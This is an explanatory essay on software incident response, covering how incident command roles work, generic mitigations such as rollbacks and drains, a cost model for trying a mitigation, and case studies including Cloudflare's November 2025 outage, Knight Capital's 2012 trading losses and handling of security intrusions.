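Research on disasters raises a different doubt, about where the Incident Command System works. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), examined its use in nine disasters that involved federal search and rescue teams. They concluded that it works best under three conditions:

- the people using it already belong to a community
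- the demands on them are routine
- few new groups and improvised arrangements spring up during the response

Large disasters often meet none of these three conditions, since they involve strangers, volunteers and unfamiliar problems. Buck and colleagues therefore expected the federal government's attempt to use the system for every kind of disaster to fall short. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* similarly describes how the system succeeded in forest fires but seemingly failed after the hurricane.

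A software company meets the first condition fairly well, because its responders share an employer and often a procedure. It also has some control over the third, since outsiders cannot change the system. It is less likely to meet the second. Google's head of reliability engineering has often said that he wants only new incidents, because engineers should have fixed the cause of every old one. A company that succeeds in this will face a new technical problem in every incident. The way people organise themselves can still be routine, which is a good reason to practise it.

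Studies of fire services are more favourable. Nash, in *The Incident Command System*, draws on Bigley and Roberts (2001) and quotes the view that organisations using the system "may perform more reliably under extreme conditions". Bigley and Roberts studied a fire department, where crews know each other and fight fires for a living. Buck and colleagues would expect the system to do well in that setting, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

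Weaknesses in the system are also hard to distinguish from poor use of it. Wilson (2013), in *Lessons learned the hard way*, reports that more than five million people had taken the US government's introductory online course by April 2013, yet critics and supporters generally agreed that the way agencies implemented the system was a concern. Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, note that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States required emergency organisations to use the system, which leaves researchers with few comparable organisations that work without it.

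### Why average repair times cannot settle the question

Google says that managed incidents are resolved faster, but it bases this on its own experience and publishes no comparison. Comparing average repair times before and after introducing commanders may not reliably test the claim. Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, argued in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) that such averages are a poor guide because incident durations vary so much that chance can hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

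Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose a company has 50 incidents a year that last two hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours as well. The standard error of the yearly average, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of incidents:

120 minutes ÷ √50 ≈ 17 minutes

Both years' averages vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 24 minutes (17 × √2). Even if nothing about the response changes, the average will rise or fall by more than 24 minutes from one year to the next about one time in three.

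If commanders made every repair 10% faster, they would save 12 minutes on average, but the second year's average would still have roughly a 30% chance of being higher than the first's. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the company would need about 1,400 incidents before the change and another 1,400 after it. At 50 incidents a year, each period would last 28 years.

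A very large improvement would be easier to see. Crume and colleagues cite an account of how the retailer Lowe's cut its mean time to recovery by more than 80%. A fall of that size is unlikely to be luck if it covers a reasonable number of incidents. But a company that reorganises its incident response often improves its monitoring and repair tools at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

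The mix of incidents can also change. A company that encourages people to declare incidents early will record more small ones, which lowers the average duration even if no repair gets faster. Comparing incidents with and without a commander in the same year is no better, because companies assign commanders to the worst incidents, which would probably take longer even if the commanders helped.

Hochstein objects to the measure for another reason. A table of causes and durations leaves out how the engineers interpreted confusing signals and chose what to try, and he thinks the useful lessons are there. He wants researchers to publish detailed case studies of diagnosis and mitigation. These would show how a commander helped or got in the way, but not how often. Drills could help answer how often, since a company can give the same simulated failure to several teams, some with a commander and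 some without, and compare the results.

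## The operations lead: reducing harm before the cause is known

The commander chooses what to try, and the operations lead gets it done, reports back and proposes the next step. With only a few engineers available, the lead has to decide how many should work on stopping the harm and how many on finding its cause.

### The order of work

Google's workbook puts stopping the harm first. It lists four steps for an active incident:

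1. Assess the impact.
2. Mitigate the impact.
3. Analyse the root cause.
4. After the incident is over, repair what caused it and write a postmortem.

The commander leads a quick assessment, which determines how much risk a mitigation may carry. Most of the analysis comes after the harm has stopped, although a second group of engineers can start it earlier.

Researchers often describe a different order. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical incident in which engineers detect the problem, send it to the right team, diagnose it, and then choose a mitigation based on the root cause. The difference is partly in vocabulary, because the paper also counts new code that repairs the fault as a mitigation, but many engineers do work in this order.

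Great Circle lets engineers go straight to the repair, which it calls "fixing forward", only if they are very confident and can show that customers will suffer less that way. An engineer who thinks they know the cause would rather correct it than undo a week of colleagues' work. But Great Circle warns that software always takes longer to write, test and release than people expect, so customers may wait a long time for a repair that is almost ready. New code can also have bugs, so the first repair may need a second.

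### Why a location can be enough

Google argues that engineers can mitigate an incident once they know where the fault is, even if they do not know what it is. If a new release contains a hundred changes and one of them is crashing the servers, finding the bad one may take hours, but engineers can roll back to the previous release, which contains none of them. A datacenter may be failing because of its power supply, its network or its disks, and sending users to another datacenter helps in all three cases.

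The "location" can also be a point in time, a feature or a type of request. If errors began just after a release, engineers can undo the release. If every crash follows a request from the same customer, they can block that customer's requests. Such clues can mislead, because two things may happen together by chance, but engineers can learn something even from a failed attempt. During the Google Home failure, engineers moved traffic away from one group of servers and the errors followed it to other groups. This was further evidence that requests were exceeding a limit and that the servers were not broken.

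Only the operations team may change the system during an incident, partly because engineers need to know which action had which effect. If one person undoes a release while another adds servers and the errors then stop, nobody knows which change worked or which is safe to reverse. Two sensible actions can also conflict, for example if one engineer moves users to a datacenter just as another restarts its servers.

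The operations lead can make changes or assign them to members of the team, and anyone else with an idea can bring it to the lead. A good idea may have to wait a few minutes, but the delay is usually worth it to avoid an accident like Malcolm's.

After each change, the team checks whether it worked. In the incidents studied in *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), engineers looked at whether the measurements that had triggered the alert were returning to normal, and whether they were doing so as quickly as the engineers' theory predicted.

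### Six generic mitigations

A generic mitigation works against outages with many causes. According to O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations*, its most important property is that engineers can use it without fully understanding the outage. Google warns that these actions are blunt and may disrupt the service in other ways. It suggests reading old postmortems to decide which mitigations to build.

A **rollback** returns software, configuration or data to an earlier version that worked. It addresses any fault introduced by a recent change, whether a programming error or a wrong setting. AI companies can do much the same with a model. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha et al., 2026) reproduces Google's report of an April 2022 incident in which a configuration change delayed Gmail messages around the world. Google rolled the change back, and the service was normal again within 65 minutes.

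A rollback also removes every useful change in the same release, so it is easier when releases are small. It does not correct data that the faulty version has already written. Sillito and Kutomi describe an engineer who rightly suspected a new release and began to roll it back. Bad data remained in a cache, a store of recently used results, and made the old version look faulty too, so the engineer abandoned the rollback. According to slides from the DevOps Institute, rollbacks are also difficult when several components depend on each other and the structure of their data keeps changing. A company should keep old versions ready to install, make sure they can read newer data, and practise rolling back.

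A **drain** moves traffic away from a failing part of the system. It helps with almost any local fault, including a power cut, a broken network link or a bad release that has reached only one region. The rest of the system has to carry the extra traffic. If a service has five equal datacenters and drains one, the load on each of the others rises by 25%, so each must normally run below 80% of its capacity. If the fault is everywhere, a drain only moves users from one broken place to another. To drain traffic, a company needs spare capacity, up-to-date copies of its data in several places, and a quick way to redirect traffic.

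**Adding capacity.** Extra servers or storage help with an overload, whether it comes from new customers, slow code or programs that keep repeating failed requests. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's cases, a configuration change activated new code that sent too much traffic to a database. The engineers enlarged the database and left the new code running. Extra capacity costs money and may only delay the overload if demand keeps growing. It may not help at all if the bottleneck is elsewhere, and extra web servers can make an overloaded database worse by sending it more requests. Adding capacity can also be slow. Another team in the study took a week to enlarge a system that was losing data. Teams can prepare by keeping spare machines, tools that bring them into service automatically, and tests that show which part of the system will run out of capacity first.

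**Shedding load** means refusing some requests so that the service can answer the rest. This helps with an overload when engineers cannot add capacity quickly enough, and it can protect servers that would otherwise crash again as soon as they restart. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, engineers limited new connections for this reason before rebooting their service. Users whose requests are refused are worse off, at least for a while. Engineers need to decide beforehand which requests matter most and build limits that they can adjust. They should also make client programs wait before retrying, or the refusals will produce more traffic.

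**Switching off a feature** works for any fault inside the feature and also removes the load it creates. In July 2022, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to their support requests. Google disabled attachments and rolled back a configuration change, and customers could still open requests throughout. However, everyone loses the feature, including people for whom it was working, and other parts of the product may depend on it. Engineers should build the switch in advance and check that the rest of the product works without the feature. Sillito and Kutomi report one incident in which engineers had to create a switch for a damaged feature during the response.

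**Isolating a bad input.** A single request, file or customer can trigger a hidden bug repeatedly. Great Circle gives the example of temporarily blocking a user whose requests seem to crash the server. This works whatever the bug is, as long as engineers can recognise the input that triggers it. But the blocked user may have done nothing wrong, and someone else may send a similar request later. Engineers also need logs that connect each crash to the request before it, and a way to block one customer or set aside one file without stopping everything else.

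### How likely does a mitigation need to be to work?

Engineers rarely know whether a mitigation will work. The following model, an original illustration and not a published rule, roughly estimates how likely success must be to justify trying one.

Suppose an incident causes harm at a constant rate r, such as 1,000 failed requests a minute. Diagnosing and repairing the fault takes T minutes. A mitigation takes m minutes and has a probability p of stopping the harm. Its side effects cause additional harm c, measured in the same units, which is equivalent to c/r minutes of outage.

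If the engineers go straight to diagnosis, the total harm is rT. If they try the mitigation first and it fails, they start the diagnosis m minutes late. The expected harm is then:

rm + c + (1 − p)rT

This is less than rT when:

p > (m + c/r)/T

Suppose that diagnosis and repair would take 120 minutes, the mitigation takes 10, and its side effects are as bad as 5 minutes of outage. Trying the mitigation is then as bad as 15 minutes of outage, but it could save 120. The threshold is 15/120, or 12.5%, so the engineers should try the mitigation even if it has only a one-in-seven chance of working.

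If different people mitigate and diagnose at the same time, a failed attempt does not delay the diagnosis. The expected harm is c + prm + (1 − p)rT, and the threshold falls to:

p > c/(r(T − m))

With the same numbers, this is 5/110, or about 4.5%. An operations lead with enough staff should therefore put one group on mitigation and another on the cause.

The same reasoning applies when the engineers can try several independent mitigations one after another. They should start with the one that has the highest p/(m + c/r). For example, they should try a drain with a 20% chance of success and an m + c/r of 5 minutes before a rollback with a 40% chance and an m + c/r of 15 minutes, because the drain has a higher chance of success per minute.

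The model leaves out several reasons to act. The harm may grow, and engineers often underestimate how long a repair will take. A failed mitigation can also rule out a possible cause, as the Google Home drain did.

The formula also leaves out reasons to wait. Some incidents end without any action. Engineers have to guess p, and ten minutes of investigation may turn a 10% guess into a 60% one by showing which region or release is at fault. Most importantly, the formula treats c as fixed and known, but a mitigation can destroy data or turn a partial outage into a total one. The formula therefore suits actions that engineers have tested and can undo, but is a poor guide to improvised ones.

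### The Google Kubernetes Engine outage

In the Google cloud outage where a more experienced colleague took over command, the engineers had no generic mitigation to try. The outage affected Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs clusters (groups of computers that work together) for cloud customers. At 6:41 a.m. one Thursday, Zara, the on-call engineer in London, received an alert that attempts to create new clusters were failing. Existing clusters still worked. She confirmed that the failures affected real customers and declared an incident at 7:06.

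For more than an hour, Zara and her colleagues read logs and tested the network, the available computing resources and the system that issues security certificates. Each part seemed to work on its own. At about 8:45 a senior engineer, Il-Seong, arrived at the Seattle office and checked the timing of that day's release, which turned out not to be the cause. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined, but they had found neither the cause nor a way to reduce the harm. Il-Seong then took command, set up a formal structure and made Zara operations lead.

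A security engineer responded to an appeal to all the relevant teams and noticed that the program for signing certificates was not starting. The program needed an image, a packaged copy of software, that appeared to be corrupt. A colleague managed to download the image in the United States but not in Europe, and at 9:56 the team had a plausible cause.

The image came from Docker Hub, a public software store run by another company. Il-Seong assigned one group to ask that company for a fix and another to make new clusters fetch the image from Google's own store. The second task meant rebuilding software, which took about an hour. At 10:59, with 90% of the work done, the engineers found another place that used the bad image and had to start again.

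Meanwhile an engineer named Tugay suggested intercepting the requests to Docker Hub and answering them with a copy held by Google. When he began setting this up, he found that Google was already doing it, and that the corrupt image was Google's copy. The team responsible deleted it at 11:59, and by 12:11 p.m. the errors had stopped.

Google judges that a tool for returning all images to a known good version would have ended the outage by 10 a.m. This seems optimistic. It allows only four minutes after the discovery at 9:56, when the team still thought the bad image was on Docker Hub. A rollback that fetched its images through Google's European copy might have failed too. Even if Google is right, the tool would have saved about 2 hours and 10 minutes of a five-and-a-half-hour response, because the engineers spent most of the morning locating the problem.

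Judging by the model, they should not have waited that long. The outage lasted another 305 minutes after Zara declared the incident, so a rollback that took 15 minutes in total would have been worth trying even with a 5% chance of success. Nobody knew at 7:06 how long the diagnosis would take. An hour without progress was a good reason to try any safe mitigation, but the team had none available.

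Google says the outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, but its timeline shows only 5 hours and 30 minutes between the first alert at 6:41 and the end of the errors at 12:11. The failures may have begun at about 5:30, before the monitoring system detected them, or Google's stated duration may be a mistake.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The software that handles customers' traffic crashed because the larger file exceeded its size limit. Customers' websites began returning errors at 11:28.

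The symptoms misled some engineers into suspecting an attack. The database generated a new file every five minutes. At first only some of its machines had the new permissions, so a good file sometimes replaced a bad one and the whole network briefly recovered. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, failed at the same time.

The team first worked on Workers KV, a storage service that many of Cloudflare's other products use. It tried redirecting traffic and limiting some accounts, but this didn't restore the service. At 13:05 it switched Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an older version of the traffic software. That version had the same fault, but the effects were less severe, and errors fell in both services and in the products that relied on them.

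By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. Several groups worked on different repairs, and the fastest was to restore an earlier copy of the file. The engineers stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24, tested the old one, and had it in place everywhere by 14:30. Most traffic then returned to normal. A backlog of login attempts made Cloudflare's control panel hard to use until the engineers added capacity at about 15:30. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06, partly because returning users overloaded some of them.

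The partial bypass came 32 minutes before the diagnosis, so it spared some customers harm while the team looked for the cause. It did not help most websites. A rollback worked for those, but the engineers could choose it only once they knew which file to replace. The network recovered each time a good file arrived, so undoing the 11:05 database change early on would probably have ended the outage sooner. But nobody had connected that change to the outage, and a company of this size makes many changes in a morning.

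Cloudflare plans to build more switches that turn off a feature across its whole network. A switch for the bot detection software might have saved most of the 53 minutes between the diagnosis and the global repair, though customers would have been without that protection for a while. The switch would have done little in the first two hours, when the engineers did not know which feature to turn off.

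### What engineers do in real incidents

Sillito and Kutomi analysed 30 incidents. They learned about 15 by interviewing eight experienced engineers, and found the other 15 by looking through 584 public reports for ones with enough detail. Ten of the incidents began when someone released new code or a new configuration.

Engineers rolled something back in only five of the 30 cases. They released a repair in seven, added capacity in seven, cleaned up or restored data in six, and restarted, reinstalled or reactivated something in nine. Some incidents involved several of these actions. The engineers who preferred a repair to a rollback did so because a rollback might remove too many other changes and might leave damaged data behind.

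In 29 of the 30 cases, the mitigation seemed to address a cause that the engineers had already investigated. In the other, the engineers assumed a failed release was to blame and rolled it back without looking further, which worked. The sample probably understates how often engineers mitigate before finding the cause. Sillito and Kutomi chose public reports that described an investigation, and their interviewees tended to recall memorable incidents, so the sample probably leaves out many outages that someone ended in ten minutes with a routine rollback.

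One incident in the study supports acting sooner. A service was running out of memory, and its engineers saw that the problem had started around the time of a configuration change. They could not see how the change would use up memory, so they left it in place and spent several hours examining the contents of the memory with special tools. The change had combined with an older bug to cause the leak. The engineers later wished they had rolled it back, which "would have fixed it and given information about root cause".

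*How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied a larger set of incidents at Microsoft. In a talk of the same name, Satarin (2023) summarises their figures for 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and meeting service.

| How the engineers ended the harm | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% |
| Infrastructure change, such as adding capacity or moving traffic | 21.1% |
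| External fix | 15.8% |
| Configuration fix | 13.2% |
| Ad hoc fix | 11.8% |
| Code fix | 7.9% |
| None needed, because the problem was temporary | 7.9% |

Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, yet engineers ended nearly 80% of all incidents without repairing either. When the cause was a configuration bug, they used a rollback in 47% of cases and corrected the configuration in only 21%. Incidents that ended with a manual repair to code or configuration took significantly longer to mitigate than those that ended with a rollback.

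This is the best evidence that generic mitigations are useful, but it does not prove that they are faster in a given incident. Engineers can roll back only when a recent change caused the problem, and such incidents may be easier to solve anyway. The figures also do not show how often engineers acted before they knew the cause, since an engineer can fully diagnose a bug before rolling back the change. The sample covers one Microsoft product and leaves out about 35% of incidents because their postmortems were incomplete.

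### Whether AI diagnosis weakens the case

Engineers increasingly ask AI to help with diagnosis. If AI could find the cause within seconds, mitigating first might seem like a waste of time. In the model above, a shorter T means that a mitigation needs better odds of success to be worthwhile. The table keeps the other numbers the same, with a mitigation that takes 10 minutes and side effects worth 5.

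| Time for diagnosis and repair | Threshold if the same people do both | Threshold if separate people do each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| 60 minutes | 25% | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 100% |

However, T includes repair time. The Kubernetes engineers needed about an hour to rebuild their software, and an instant diagnosis would not have shortened that. If half of the original 120 minutes is repair time, even a perfect, instant diagnosis only raises the threshold to 25% when the same people do both jobs. AI can also write the repair, but engineers still have to test and release it.

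Diagnostic tools also make mistakes. Tran and colleagues tested eight language models on CloudIR-Bench, a collection of 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Each model had to predict an incident's root cause and mitigation from its title and a short summary. The researchers removed sentences that gave away the answers. They checked three models' predictions by hand for 125 incidents, 25 from each service.

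The models identified 26.4% of the root causes and 25.9% of the mitigations correctly. Most of the correct answers were vague, and only 7 of the 375 predicted causes matched the real one precisely. In the case of the support requests without attachments, one model's answer was a "backend service, API, or database", when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Its proposed mitigation was to identify the root cause and implement a fix, which is useless advice in an emergency. Google had mitigated the problem by switching off the feature and rolling back the change.

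Suppose, again with invented numbers, that diagnosis and repair each take an hour and engineers need 15 minutes to check a suggestion from the tool. A correct suggestion saves 45 minutes and a wrong one adds 15, so the tool has to be right more than 25% of the time to save any time on average. At 26.4% accuracy, it would save an average of less than a minute per incident. At 90%, it would save 39 minutes, and the threshold for trying a mitigation first would rise from 12.5% to about 18.5%.

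The benchmark probably underestimates what current tools can do. The three models date from 2025 and had only a short text to read, whereas a tool inside a company can read logs, measurements and the list of recent changes. Stronger models have also appeared since. Ahmed and colleagues found more enthusiasm in an earlier study at Microsoft, where they trained older models on past incidents. They interviewed 25 engineers about incidents they had handled, and about 70% rated the models' usefulness at three or more out of five. One engineer was impressed that a model found a cause the team had discovered only in the postmortem. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would prolong the investigation.

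The Microsoft Teams figures are another reason to doubt that faster diagnosis will remove the need for prepared mitigations. In about 30% of those incidents, poor documentation, poor procedures or manual work delayed the mitigation even after the engineers knew the cause. A complex root cause was the main source of delay in only 7.2%, although the reason for the delay was unclear in more than a quarter.

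AI tools may be most useful for finding the location of a fault. A tool that compares the time errors began with the time of each recent change could have pointed Cloudflare's engineers to the 11:05 database update, and they could have undone it without knowing about the duplicate rows. Such tools would make the first mitigation more likely to work, which would strengthen the case for mitigating first. The operations lead should still approve each change a tool proposes, especially if the tool can change the system itself.

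## When acting before understanding makes things worse

A mitigation can work and still leave the service in danger. It can also spread the fault, destroy evidence or warn an intruder, and the decision rule for trying a mitigation does not account for these harms. An operations lead can learn to recognise the sign of each of these failures.

### The harm stops but the fault stays

In 2017, a new Google Home release made speakers request voice-recognition files far too often. Mitigation worked every time, stopping the harm to users on three occasions by Google's count. After the team raised the servers' limit a second time, customers reported that the problem had gone away. The team let the release continue, and the errors returned that weekend.

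The first response had been better, because the developer on call stopped the release when only a quarter of users had it. The team then wrongly blamed a bug that restarted the speech software whenever a speaker renewed its registration. The explanation was plausible because the bug did add some traffic, and the team planned to fix the bug after the release.

The team could have seen the danger with simple arithmetic, even without knowing the cause. If a speaker with the new software makes 50 times as many requests as one with the old, the servers receive about 13 times their normal load when a quarter of speakers are updated, about 25 times when half are, and 50 times when all are. A limit that holds when a quarter are updated may therefore fail when all are, because the load is almost four times as high. This calculation assumes that people use all the speakers equally, and Google does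 not publish the limits. But the team knew the fetch rate and the share of users from the first day.

Google's view that the release should have waited until the cause was found seems right for a speaker, because a late update inconveniences few people. Waiting would do more harm if the release contained an urgent security fix. A team could then reasonably continue without a full diagnosis if it moved in small steps, on working days, and stopped as soon as requests rose faster than predicted. The Google Home release passed the halfway point early on a Saturday, when few developers were available.

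The case is weak evidence against mitigating first, because stopping the release was itself a mitigation and had almost no downside. The team's mistake was to replace that mitigation with one that worked only up to a certain load, and then to treat the end of the complaints as proof that its explanation was right.

A workaround can hide a fault for much longer than two weeks. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi studied, each new installation of an application left the previous version on the server. An engineer had been manually running a script to delete the old copies. When he left the team, his colleagues did not know about the task, so the disk eventually filled up and the service failed.

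One sign of this failure is that engineers have to repeat a mitigation. Another is evidence that the accepted explanation does not account for, such as the errors the Google Home developers kept seeing on the speakers, which did not seem to match any problem on the servers. When a team raises the same limit a second time, the operations lead should freeze whatever is adding to the load and give someone the sole job of finding the cause.

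### The mitigation does the damage

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software traded out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

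The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on an old feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 engineers moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and did not retest the feature. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete.

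The router ran on eight servers, and a technician copied the new code to only seven. When the market opened, those seven worked correctly, but the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending small orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's engineers looked for the source of the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse, but did not state when in the 45 minutes the engineers removed the code or how much of the loss the removal caused.

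A rollback restores only the software, and the orders were already arriving in a new form that the old software could not handle safely. Removing the new code was still a natural thing to try, because the trouble had begun on its first day and a rollback is the usual answer to a bad release. Before calling an earlier version "known to work", an operations lead should ask whether it will work with today's inputs and data.

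The engineers could have removed the code from one server first. If that server had then sent far more orders, they could have put the code back and left the other six alone. But they might have had trouble noticing the increase, because Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have been a better choice, because it would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to do this. Disconnecting would have held up customers' orders, which a firm of Knight's size would not do lightly, but the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Senior staff could see an unusually large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not show the account's $2 million limit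 and could not stop the trading.

Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them that morning. Searching them for the router's name might have led the engineers to the old feature before they changed the healthy servers.

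Automatic mitigations carry the same risk. Sillito and Kutomi describe an incident that began with a brief network outage. The software managing a group of databases reacted by rearranging them in a way the company's applications did not support, and users had degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes. An engineer might have waited briefly to see whether the network came back.

When a mitigation is causing damage, the harm grows or appears somewhere new soon after responders apply it. The operations lead should normally undo the mitigation before trying anything else. Undoing it may stop the extra damage, and also tests whether the mitigation was responsible.

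### The action destroys the evidence

Restarting a computer clears its memory, and rebuilding it overwrites its disk, so either can remove the only record of what went wrong. In another incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe, a new release wrote log entries so fast that the disks filled up and the system failed. The engineers traced the full disks to the logs and then to the new code, rolled back the release, and cleaned up the logs. Deleting the logs first would have freed disk space sooner, but it might have removed the clue that led the engineers to the release, and the disks would soon have filled again.

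| Evidence | What can destroy it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, running programs and open network connections | A restart | Copy the memory to another machine, or take a snapshot of a virtual machine that includes its memory |
| Logs stored on the machine | A rebuild, or clearing a full disk | Copy them to another server |
| Files on the disk | A rebuild, or restoring a backup over them | Take a snapshot, or keep the disk and install a new one |
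| Software versions and settings | A rollback | Write them in the incident document with the time of each change |

Engineers should first save the evidence that will disappear soonest, which is usually the contents of memory. They can arrange to save much of the rest before an incident. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a US government guide, advises companies to constantly transfer logs to a few separate log servers. A company that does this can rebuild a machine without losing its logs.

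The delay from copying data depends mainly on how much there is. Noting the software versions and copying recent logs may take a minute or two. Copying 64 gigabytes of memory takes, at best, about eight and a half minutes over a network connection of one gigabit per second, and just under a minute over one ten times as fast. An engineer who has never done it will need longer.

Eight minutes per machine is too long when customers have no service. If the same fault affects many machines, the team can take one out of service, leave it running for the investigation, and restart the others immediately. This delays recovery only by the time needed to redirect that machine's traffic, but the service must be able to manage without the machine.

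Responders are sometimes right to accept losing evidence. If a bug is likely to return, its evidence will probably return too, and the team can prepare to capture it. But an intruder may leave a trace only once, and the company may need it for a prosecution. Still, NIST does not expect formal evidence handling in every incident, since most malware infections never lead to a court case. It tells companies to weigh the chance of prosecution against the cost of keeping the data and the equipment needed to read it.

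Before acting, the operations lead should check whether a machine holds the only copy of anything the team has not yet examined. If a restart ends the problem and nobody can explain why, that is a sign the team acted too soon.

### An intruder can react

Google uses the same command roles for break-ins as for outages but reverses the order of work. The crisis management chapter of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* explains that engineers in an outage fix the system first and investigate afterwards, because nobody is working against the repair. In a break-in, the attacker may be watching the responders and working against them, so a security team has to finish its investigation before it tries to correct anything.

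In *Recovery and Aftermath*, a later chapter of the same book, Perry, O'Connor and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Investigators find six systems that an attacker controls, but they do not know how the attacker got in. The recovery team takes all six offline and rebuilds them. The attacker, who also controls a seventh system, sees them disappear and starts destroying whatever is still within reach. According to Google, an attacker who wants to stay may instead go quiet, and the investigators then learn nothing more about where else to look.

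Partial containment is likely when an intruder has several ways in. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding each of six ways in, and finding one does not help it find the others. Its chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If further investigation raises the chance of finding each one to 99%, the chance of finding all six rises to about 94%.

Many ordinary repairs can alert an attacker. Google lists locking accounts, changing passwords and taking systems offline too early. It also warns novices against scanning the attacker's machines. Even logging in to investigate is risky, because an administrator who signs in to a compromised server may expose a password with broad access to the attacker. Google recommends installing software beforehand so responders can collect evidence remotely without logging in. If the attacker might be reading the company's email or chat, responders should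 meet in person or use new laptops and accounts unconnected to the company's systems.

#### Watching first or cutting off at once

The argument for watching an intruder first is that a team can remove the intruder completely only if it knows everywhere the intruder has been. Perry and colleagues report that security responders now generally agree on waiting to act until they fully understand an intrusion. Google adds that teams rarely conclude in postmortems that starting five minutes sooner would have helped, but often conclude that a few minutes of planning would have.

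Responders have reason to act at once because the intruder keeps working in the meantime. NIST warns that redirecting an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can observe the attacker, can be dangerous because the delay could let the attacker gain more access or break into other systems. It tells the response team to consult the legal department before trying this. NIST also suggests that companies let their security software contain some threats automatically, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network.

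These positions differ less than they appear to. Google makes an exception for an imminent and clearly identifiable risk, and Perry and colleagues would consider acting early against an attacker who is already stealing sensitive data or destroying systems. NIST asks companies to balance quick recovery against the value of observation. Neither side gives figures on how intrusions end under each approach.

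Google's worked example may understate the harm that watching an attacker before removing them can do. In this invented case, staff report a suspicious account at noon, and the team removes the attacker the following afternoon. The attacker turns out to have been mining digital currency on the company's computers, so the company loses only some computing time by waiting more than 24 hours. The team could not have known that on the first day, when the attacker had administrator access and might have been copying customers' data.

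Waiting is worthwhile only if the team can see what the intruder is doing. A small company with poor logs learns little by watching and should usually disconnect the affected systems. A company that watches should decide beforehand what would make it stop waiting, such as an attempt to copy customer records, and have someone ready to cut the connection. According to Google, executives usually make such decisions on the incident commander's advice. A commander might decide alone only in an extreme case, such as when a control system must be shut down to prevent a catastrophe on the power grid.

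A company that cannot do without a compromised database can take a middle course by moving it to a separate network and restricting the traffic in and out. This limits what the attacker can do while the team builds a replacement. Perry and colleagues warn that a replacement planned for two weeks may take six months, and by then someone may have forgotten why the database was isolated and reconnected it. They suggest putting highly visible stickers on isolated machines and monitoring the network for those machines' addresses.

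The operations lead first has to realise that there is an intruder. Warning signs include an account nobody recognises, activity under the name of an engineer who was away, and a malicious program that returns after the team deletes it. Strange behaviour alone proves little. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack during an outage they had caused themselves. If the team is unsure, it can save evidence and ask a security specialist to look at the logs before it rebuilds anything. Meanwhile, it can still drain traffic from a broken region, though an intruder may notice that too.

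### Conditions for returning to normal

Teams can agree on when to restore a service but understand the condition differently. In Google's example, responders promise to turn a service back on "when the attack is mitigated". The product team may think this means deleting the attacker's tools, while the security team may mean that the attacker has no way back in. Google recommends spelling out the condition and avoiding vague assurances. "We're pretty sure" that the malicious software is gone is less useful to a commander than a list of which systems the team has and hasn't checked.

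After an ordinary fault, a company can often restore the service without knowing the cause, for example by returning to the previous release. But engineers need to know the cause before they resume what they stopped, such as a release, a feature or traffic to a region, unless they can resume it in small steps and reverse each one. The service must also be able to handle the full load. Google Home met none of these conditions on June 1, although most users were satisfied.

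The conditions for restoring systems are stricter after an intrusion. NIST recommends that the company deal with the root causes before it puts restored systems back into use. Staff should check the backups for corruption and signs of compromise before restoring them, then check the restored systems too. They should bring essential services back in the right order, confirm with each system's owner that the system works, and keep monitoring it. They should also look for the intruder on other likely targets, because an attack they miss there could continue indefinitely.

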